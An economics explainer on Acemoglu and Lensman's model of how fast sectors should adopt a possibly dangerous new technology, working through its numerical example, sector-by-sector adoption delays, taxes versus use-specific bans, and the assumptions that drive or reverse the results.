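A sector should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the product of four things: the probability that the technology is dangerous, the chance that a dangerous technology causes a disaster soon, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the lasting damage if it can't. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so more sectors should switch.

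In the numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that had adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

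In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because they assume that damage grows with capabilities, so faster improvement also brings more danger. Working through their formula shows that adoption doesn't slow in every sector. With the faster technology, the sectors with least to lose switch after about 9 years instead of 18, while those with most to lose wait about 59 years instead of 43. This supports treating uses differently more than it supports slowing all of them.

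Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow them down, but it couldn't stop a dangerous sector from adopting first if the companies in it had little to lose. A temporary ban on adoption in the most dangerous sectors could prevent this while leaving other sectors free to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the AI Act's regulation by use, as long as governments update the rules as they learn.

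The long delays depend on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. If it began twice as productive, about a quarter of the sectors should switch immediately in the 2.6% case. Another is that the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it, whereas real developers rely on customers' money to build the next model. A third is that a single planner decides for everyone, so no rival country can go ahead alone.

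Changing some assumptions reverses the results. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. If the damage were smaller than the output the technology produced, faster improvement would justify faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse. And if people learn about harms mainly through use, as Gans assumes, waiting may leave them no better informed.
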